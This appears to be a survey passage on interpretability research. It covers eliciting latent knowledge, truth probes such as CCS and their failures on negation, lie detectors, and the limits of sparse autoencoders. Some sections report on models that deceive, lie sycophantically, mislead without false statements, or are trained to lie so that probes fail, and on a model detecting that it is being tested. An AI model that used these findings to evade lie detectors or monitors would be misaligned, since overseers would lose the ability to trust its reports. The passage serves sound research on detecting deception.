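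One could extract this information by training a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right. A direct translator converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the predicted footage to infer what a person watching it would conclude. If a plan replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better.

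Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator and find a possible failure in almost every one. The vault's operator, who would know about tricks an observer would miss, could label the footage. AI assistants could also teach people more about how the vault works. In both cases, training could still produce a simulator of a better-informed human, which would fail on any trick that human couldn't understand.

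Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, even "there is a person in the room" needs a long definition, whereas the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Penalising slow reporters has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues thought a cleverly designed data set might overcome it.

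In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the task of matching a predictor's concepts to human ones ontology identification, though strictly the term covers a simplified case in which the predictor reasons with a network of variables linked by probabilities. They reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure. Their argument therefore shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show that real networks learn human simulators. They were also unsure how much of the overall problem ontology identification accounts for, and gave both 50% and 5% as possibilities.

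A forum post, *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, applies the same reasoning to the concept of a tree. People follow some procedure to judge whether an object is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool them. A model trained to predict what people write benefits from learning this procedure, including its mistakes, because people will call the fake a tree. Knowing whether the object is actually a tree, as people would judge it after studying biology for as long as they liked, is less useful for predicting text. That judgment may not even be well defined, since their conclusions might never settle. A researcher who finds a clean "tree" direction and confirms it on thousands of photographs may still have found only the human procedure.

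One commenter objected that a model rewarded for acting in the real world would have to learn how human words correspond to things. The post's author replied that a person still gives the reward, and a papier-mâché tree could fool that person. Another commenter suggested that the human procedure might be good enough for a system that only has to be honest and help build its successor. The author found this plausible and said the worry was about far more capable systems.

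The author's main hope is that the concept "actually a tree" might also be useful for the model's own predictions. For instance, distinguishing wood from papier-mâché would help a model predict what heavy rain will do to the object.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

If human labels favour the wrong concept, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* with a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

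The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question becomes a pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the researchers record the model's activation for each. The two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

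L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe's final answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers scored the probe both ways and kept the better result, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

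Across five models and ten data sets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also showed the models wrongly answered questions to encourage wrong answers. This reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In 2022, these results looked like early evidence that a probe could recover what a model had learned even when its output was wrong.

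Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. When the number is even, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text, and when it is odd, it does the reverse. The loss is exactly zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is never undecided. They also proved that any CCS probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing the loss, if the loss is first made symmetrical.

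These proofs show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. So Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each film review they gave to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS's accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

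In a more realistic test, the text described Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and included her verdict on the review, which was chosen at random. CCS then predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and always misclassified texts about companies. The text included examples of these errors but not her opinion on the passage being classified. Almost half the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies but did well on other topics.

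The probes had not necessarily found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the text states her verdict, a probe could do equally well by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the verdict matches the one in the proposed answer. They also compared CCS with a standard technique that finds the direction along which activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two gave similar answers, which suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little to CCS's results. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, and that CCS then implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

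Stricter logical tests may not solve the problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If those beliefs are roughly consistent, they will pass the same tests as the model's own knowledge.

### Why "not" confused the probes

Probes trained with labels have a more basic problem in that they can fail when a statement is negated. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe developed by Azaria and Mitchell, using a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta. After training on other topics, the probe was 81–83% accurate on scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun," but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Guessing would have given about 50%, so the probe often got the answer backwards. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to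 the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%.

They also tested CCS on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50–57%. In two of the three layers they examined, the probe had mostly learned which sentence contained the negation, even though they had subtracted the averages.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested why a probe might reverse its answers on statements containing "not". Simple statements about cities tend to be true when they pair closely associated words, such as "Paris" and "France". "Paris is not in France" pairs the same two words but is false. A probe trained only on statements without "not" could therefore learn association instead of truth. Training on both kinds of statement should discourage this, and it improved accuracy on new topics. In two larger models from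 Meta's LLaMA-2 family, probes trained only on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Shifting activations along the directions the probes found also changed whether a model labelled a statement true or false.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the direction represents how probable a piece of text is. In negated statements about cities, true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. For example, the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in data like this. These results make it much less likely that the direction represents only word association or probability. But Marks and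 Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, with no common misconceptions like the goldfish one in Nina's table, and they acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

Later work found that whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities scored nearly 1 on similar statements and nearly 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

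Bürger and colleagues found two truth-related directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't. Poulis and colleagues later found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers and fades in later ones. Bürger and colleagues had studied a layer where the two directions are about equally strong, so their result depended partly on which layer they studied and was less general than it had seemed.

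This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed only the last few layers of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. That fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transfer better in larger models.

### Recent tests of truth probes

Probes also do worse on harder statements, even in layers where negation causes no trouble. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France," with two cities listed. It scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations did carry the answer for longer lists, but the probe trained on short lists couldn't detect it. Probes trained on two-step sums also scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. Length may explain some of the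 difference, since the harder statements were longer. Phrasing mattered too, as adding "Is the following correct?" rotated the truth direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested wider transfer, mainly on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This result is impressive, but it is unclear what the probe had learned. The fictional truths include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor," and the ethical ones include "I told the jury the correct information," which counts as true because telling a jury the truth is morally right. A direction that groups these with the boiling point of water may be closer to what people would approve of than to truth.

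The same probes nearly failed on two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other kind, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers count a true statement as the lie because it defies the request. On this second test, a probe for truth should score near 0 and a probe for obeying the user near 1, so the actual score fits neither.

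A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. The researchers conclude that general and narrow truth directions both exist, and that poor transfer between domains doesn't rule out a general one. It is less clear whether the model uses the general direction. Pushing activations along it made the model slightly less confident in correct answers, while pushing along narrow directions made the model more confident in them. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the raw language model, but only 0.62 after the training that turns it into a chat assistant.

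In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) studied cases like Nina's belief about the Moon. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. In that comparison, a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the model is playing a conspiracy theorist.

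Part of the difficulty is the category of truth itself. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false, and even a perfect truth probe would not flag a misleading statement that is true. Other statements, such as "France is hexagonal," are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use a probe with more than two classes instead of the usual two.

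Ying and colleagues' remedy of training on every domain together requires labelled examples from each one, which people trying to uncover a model's hidden beliefs don't have. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) came closer to this situation by using 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The models' written reasoning revealed their hidden beliefs, which also carried over to new tasks.

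Cooney first tested four lie detectors on 31 models, with up to a trillion parameters, that had only received instructions or incentives to lie. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, both activation probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words became much less accurate. Only a detector that read the model's written reasoning still worked well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 82%. That figure is partly an artefact, because Cooney had already used written reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

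## Sparse autoencoders and the search for basic features

Researchers have to choose a concept in advance when they use a probe, and they hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would remove that requirement. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's activations, without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. If Wentworth is right that we don't get to choose the ontology, SAEs look like a way to discover it.

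The most ambitious hope for SAEs is that they would find what Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call canonical units. A canonical set is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its members can be divided further. Neurons had failed as units because so many are polysemantic, but some researchers conjectured that a large enough SAE would succeed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, explain that this would matter for safety because a full list of a model's features might let people check that the model will never lie.

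### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, with one number for each SAE latent in the dictionary. The decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation as x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one SAE latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus an offset.

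Suppose an SAE for the invented two-neuron layer in the first section has three latents, one each for cats, cars and bread. Its encoder and decoder both use the directions for these concepts, with no offsets. For the photograph of a cat, the encoder computes scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative scores to 0, and the decoder then reproduces the original activation exactly.

A real SAE has to learn its directions. Training minimises this loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

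L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths, weighted by λ. Without some pressure towards sparsity, a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons could reproduce the activations in endless ways, most of them meaningless. The penalty is based on a guess that only a few of a network's many features are present in any one input. This guess is much older than language models, and Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to 1990s work on sparse coding.

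Training also keeps every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could double the length of its directions and halve the strengths, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some newer designs enforce sparsity directly. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest strengths for each input and set the rest to zero, while BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k per input across a batch.

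### The word that went missing

Both kinds of design use sparsity as a proxy for meaning, but sparse features may not match meaningful concepts. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, a good test concept because nobody disputes its boundary. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and a large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on it. The model can output a word's first letter, and a probe trained with labels can detect that letter from the model's activations.

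For each letter, the researchers found the SAE latent that best matched the probe. In one SAE, latent 6510 activated on most words beginning with S, and anyone who looked at those words would have labelled it "starts with S". But it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, activated instead.

Latent 1085 represented the S instead, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers switched it off, the model's preference for the right letter fell far more than when they switched off any other SAE latent. If they first removed the S part of its direction, switching it off had little effect.

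The loss explains why it happens. Let f₁ be the network's direction for "starts with S" and f₂ its direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. An ordinary S-word contributes f₁, and "short" contributes f₁ + f₂. An SAE can represent "short" in either of these ways:

| Arrangement | Active on "short" | Reconstruction error | Summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SAE latents | f₁ at strength 1, f₂ at strength 1 | 0 | 2 |
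| One merged SAE latent | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 at strength √2 | 0 | about 1.41 |

The sum f₁ + f₂ has length √2, so a direction of length 1 must be active at √2 to reproduce it. This still gives a lower sparsity penalty than using two SAE latents. But the merged direction reconstructs "short" correctly only if the general SAE latent is inactive, since otherwise the output would contain too much f₁. Training therefore favors a general latent that does not activate on "short". Including f₁ in the direction for "short" does not harm reconstruction, because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while reconstruction stays perfect. In their proof it falls from 2 to 1, because they allow the merged direction to be longer than 1.

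They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only alongside another, as "short" appears only with S, the SAE latent for the general feature did not activate when the specific one was present. When the specific feature appeared with the general one only 95% of the time, the general feature's latent still activated when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

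The researchers tested hundreds of SAEs on a language model, and every one showed absorption. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. They expect their count to be too low because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent has clearly replaced it.

The bird probe in the first section missed penguins because the network grouped animals by flight. Here the network's category agrees with the human one, since the model can spell "short", and the measuring tool is at fault. The two failures look the same to someone who sees only that a unit is right about most cases and doesn't activate on a few. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on SAE latents to track behaviour such as deception, where a missed case could be dangerous. Researchers usually label SAE latents by looking at the examples that activate them most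 strongly, which wouldn't reveal the missed cases.

### Splitting, stitching and Einstein

A general SAE latent can also break up completely into more specific ones as the dictionary grows, which is called feature splitting. In one of the SAEs for Gemma, "starts with L" had split into two latents, one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

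Splitting alone is not necessarily a problem. A large-scale map shows streets where a small-scale map shows a town, and both can be accurate. If larger dictionaries only added detail, researchers could keep increasing the size until features stopped splitting. Leask and colleagues devised two tests of whether larger dictionaries only add detail.

The first, called stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that was missing. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the researchers remove the overlapping latents. Trying every combination would take too long, so they first sort the larger SAE's latents by how closely each one's direction matches that of any latent in the smaller SAE.

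"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. The second smallest dictionary had 1,536 entries, of which 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smallest SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 above its usual level, while the error of the SAE that had the entry was 0.29 above its own. The smallest SAE's errors therefore came partly from missing entries, not only from entries that were too coarse.

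Other SAE latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several latents from the smaller ones, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, can represent every coloured shape, but it needs two active entries for a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each coloured shape, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a single "blue square" entry, for the same reason that it favours absorption, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

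The second test looks for such combinations by training another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents on 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 Small SAE, with about four meta-latents active for each direction. The SAE latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini only the descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the matching SAE latent from five options. It chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 trials, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

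This is good evidence that the entries in a large dictionary are not atomic, but weaker evidence that the parts they break into are atomic. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions, and it was trained under the same pressure towards sparsity, so its entries could also have gaps or be combinations. The result also doesn't show that the network assembles Einstein out of parts. A model might look up facts about Einstein as a single unit while storing that unit in a direction that overlaps with "scientist". Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task.

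### Different random seeds

Fixing the size doesn't make the dictionary unique either. Training starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted two matched latents as shared only if the encoder and decoder both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

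For Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of the SAE latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, which is fifty times larger, 30% of about 131,000 latents were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a researcher who used a different seed might never have found it.

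The severity of this problem depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Longer training raised the overlap, and larger dictionaries lowered it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap between small SAEs trained on GPT-2. Even so, Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model actually uses. They add that if some features are curved, different SAEs may approximate them with different straight pieces.

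A much larger experiment found more consistency between SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Most latents appeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The average was probably higher than in the earlier work partly because the dictionary was smaller, with 16,384 entries, and the matching rule was looser, comparing only decoder directions.

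Removing the stable SAE latents damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones. Unstable latents are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

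Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable SAE latents, though they did not recur individually, occupied much the same part of activation space as a group in every run. Similarly, two people could describe positions on the same tabletop using different axes, one measuring along its edges and the other along its diagonals. On this account, the seed determines which axes the SAE uses within a region set by the network itself. By the researchers' measure, however, that region takes up about 60% of the dimensions of the whole space, so finding it again is only weak evidence about any particular concept.

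The researchers reduced this instability by pooling SAE latents from many runs, keeping those that recurred most often and using them to initialize a new SAE. After a little further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and was much more stable.

### Checking against known features and random directions

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so comparing SAEs can show that they disagree but not which is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation contained about 20 of these directions, and as in real networks, a few were common while most were rare. They then trained four leading SAE designs, giving each one the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

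All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as fairly good. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which explains much of the apparent contradiction. Under the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features make up roughly 55% of all the activity, so an SAE could reconstruct the activations well by learning those and approximating the rest.

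The same three designs recovered almost none of the features even in the easier version, where every feature was equally common, so uneven frequencies can't be the cause there. BatchTopK found 3 features out of 3,200. The three designs still explained about 67% of the variance, because with so many directions in only 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to almost any activation, whether or not the directions are the right ones. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so training could find the right solution, but good reconstruction didn't indicate which SAEs had found it.

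The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used these activations to compare trained SAEs with SAEs that they had prevented from learning properly. In one baseline, the decoder directions were random and fixed while the encoder trained as usual. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move only as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. If the standard tests detect real features, fully trained SAEs should beat all three baselines easily.

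The researchers tested this mainly on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 entries. The table shows their main scores, with the best baseline for each measure.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Best partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To score the interpretability of an SAE latent, one language model writes a description of the latent, and a second uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. Sparse probing measures how well a single SAE latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether changing SAE latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example making the model's output place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken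 there.

The scores are less damaging to SAEs than they seem, because no single baseline did this well on every test. The soft-frozen baseline led on causal editing but scored 0.66 on sparse probing. The baseline with a fully frozen decoder came closest on sparse probing but scored only 0.55 on causal editing. The gaps between trained SAEs and baselines were also wider elsewhere. In a later layer of Gemma, one SAE design scored 0.81 on sparse probing, against 0.74 for its best baseline. On Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs explained about 81% of the variance, against 70% or 71% for the baselines.

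The soft-frozen baseline is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that lowers the training loss, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A partial alignment of 0.6 could carry plenty of information, even if a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of lining up closely with a real feature, as Korznikov and colleagues calculate. The fully frozen decoder is a better test of randomness, and it explained only 57% of the variance.

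Sparse probing is the weakest of these evaluations. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions, single SAE latents identified human concepts nearly as well as those of a trained SAE, presumably because some matched by chance. A researcher who finds a good match for "profession" in such a dictionary has therefore learned little about the network's own categories. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

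### Nested dictionaries

Absorption follows from the training objective, so changing the objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by training nested dictionaries of increasing size. In their main experiment, the SAE had to reconstruct each activation five times, using the first 2,048 entries, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. The loss adds up all five errors. This pushes general concepts into the early entries, which must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, and leaves the later entries to represent more specific concepts.

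Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". On the activation f₁ + f₂, the "starts with S" latent can reproduce f₁, which leaves a squared error of 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Its strength has to be the same in all five reconstructions, so it can't be active in the small dictionary and inactive in the large one. Leaving "short" out of the "starts with S" category still lowers the sparsity penalty, but it now also increases the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error.

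The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B with about 40 SAE latents active at a time. The absorption rate, which is roughly the share of correctly probed words where a specific latent has taken over from the general one, was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once the dictionary was big enough to include a separate latent for that name, while the Matryoshka SAE kept both the separate latent and the general latent's response to "Lily".

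This is a large improvement, and Bussmann and colleagues take it as a sign that other faults of SAEs may also have simple fixes. But it doesn't restore the hope of finding canonical units. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that missed most of the features in the artificial data. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same features reappear from one training run to the next. The researcher also still chooses the five sizes, which influence how general a concept has to be to appear among the early features.

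### Whether it is enough for a tool to be useful

A dictionary that isn't canonical might still be useful. If SAE latents correspond to clean concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should rely less on accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses raw activations. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the training data didn't cover. SAE probes did worse than simple linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

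*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about probing under difficult conditions. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of other methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the work, adds that newer SAEs with lower reconstruction error may be no better at tasks people care about. Korznikov and colleagues later found results consistent with this using artificial data.

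One possible defence of SAEs is that they represent the network's concepts faithfully and "harmful intent", as people label it, isn't one of them. The probing results can't rule this out. But the same defence fails for first letters, because the network demonstrably had the human category and the SAE's feature for it missed some of the words in it.

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers a more promising defence. It observes that in the disappointing tests, the researchers already knew the concept they wanted and supplied it as an input. Other work tries to discover an unknown concept, and a labelled probe cannot help with that because it has to be trained on a known one. For example, an auditor may want to know what is biasing a model's decisions without having any candidates in mind, or a medical researcher may want to find out what in a set of records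 predicts an illness.

The faults of SAEs also matter less in this role. An SAE latent that misses "short" can still give someone the idea that the network tracks first letters, which they can then test properly with a labelled probe. Seed dependence is more of a problem because one run may miss what another finds, but training several SAEs would help. It is harder to say whether SAEs lead to discoveries that simpler methods would miss. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality data, which is close to the kind of discovery the position paper describes. The results looked good at first, but simple methods without SAEs achieved much the same.

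By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had turned this experience into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team plans to measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which resemble the tasks they expect to matter. The post recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning first, and developing something more complicated only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports this with work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. Nanda has also worked on the alternative, as a co-author of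 both the paper on stitching and the one on Matryoshka SAEs.

On the pragmatic view, it doesn't much matter whether an SAE latent is one of the network's real units. Williams and colleagues say much the same about choosing a decomposition to suit one's purpose, and Leask and colleagues give similar advice about dictionary size. The pragmatic view also makes failure easy to recognise, unlike the search for canonical units.

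Critics object to using a chosen score to decide which research is worthwhile. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the approach "quietly broken". A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory, so a field that funds only work with foreseeable uses may miss its most important discoveries. That argument is hard to weigh because it would justify unproductive research just as well.

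Proxy tasks usually need labels, and the grader supplying them can make mistakes. These mistakes matter a great deal for anything like Nina's program, though they may hardly matter for ordinary requests.

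## Counting and days of the week: continuous quantities cut into pieces

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for separate features, each with its own direction in activation space. But some things a network has to represent, such as temperature, are continuous. A temperature of 21 degrees is closer to 22 than to 30, and no point marks where one kind of temperature ends and another begins. Networks seem to represent many such quantities along manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space where nearby points stand for nearby values. If an SAE cuts a curve into sections and gives each one its own latent, the latents will look like categories, but their boundaries will have come from the SAE.

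### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to find manifolds. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions rather than interpreting each latent separately, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shape. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week lay in calendar order around a circle in the activations rebuilt from one of the 1,000 groups. Other groups gave the same result for months and for years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

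A two-dimensional pattern can consist of two one-dimensional features that vary independently, as latitude and longitude may. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possibilities for its vertical position. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked between 9th and 28th out of the 1,000 groups on a measure based on this definition.

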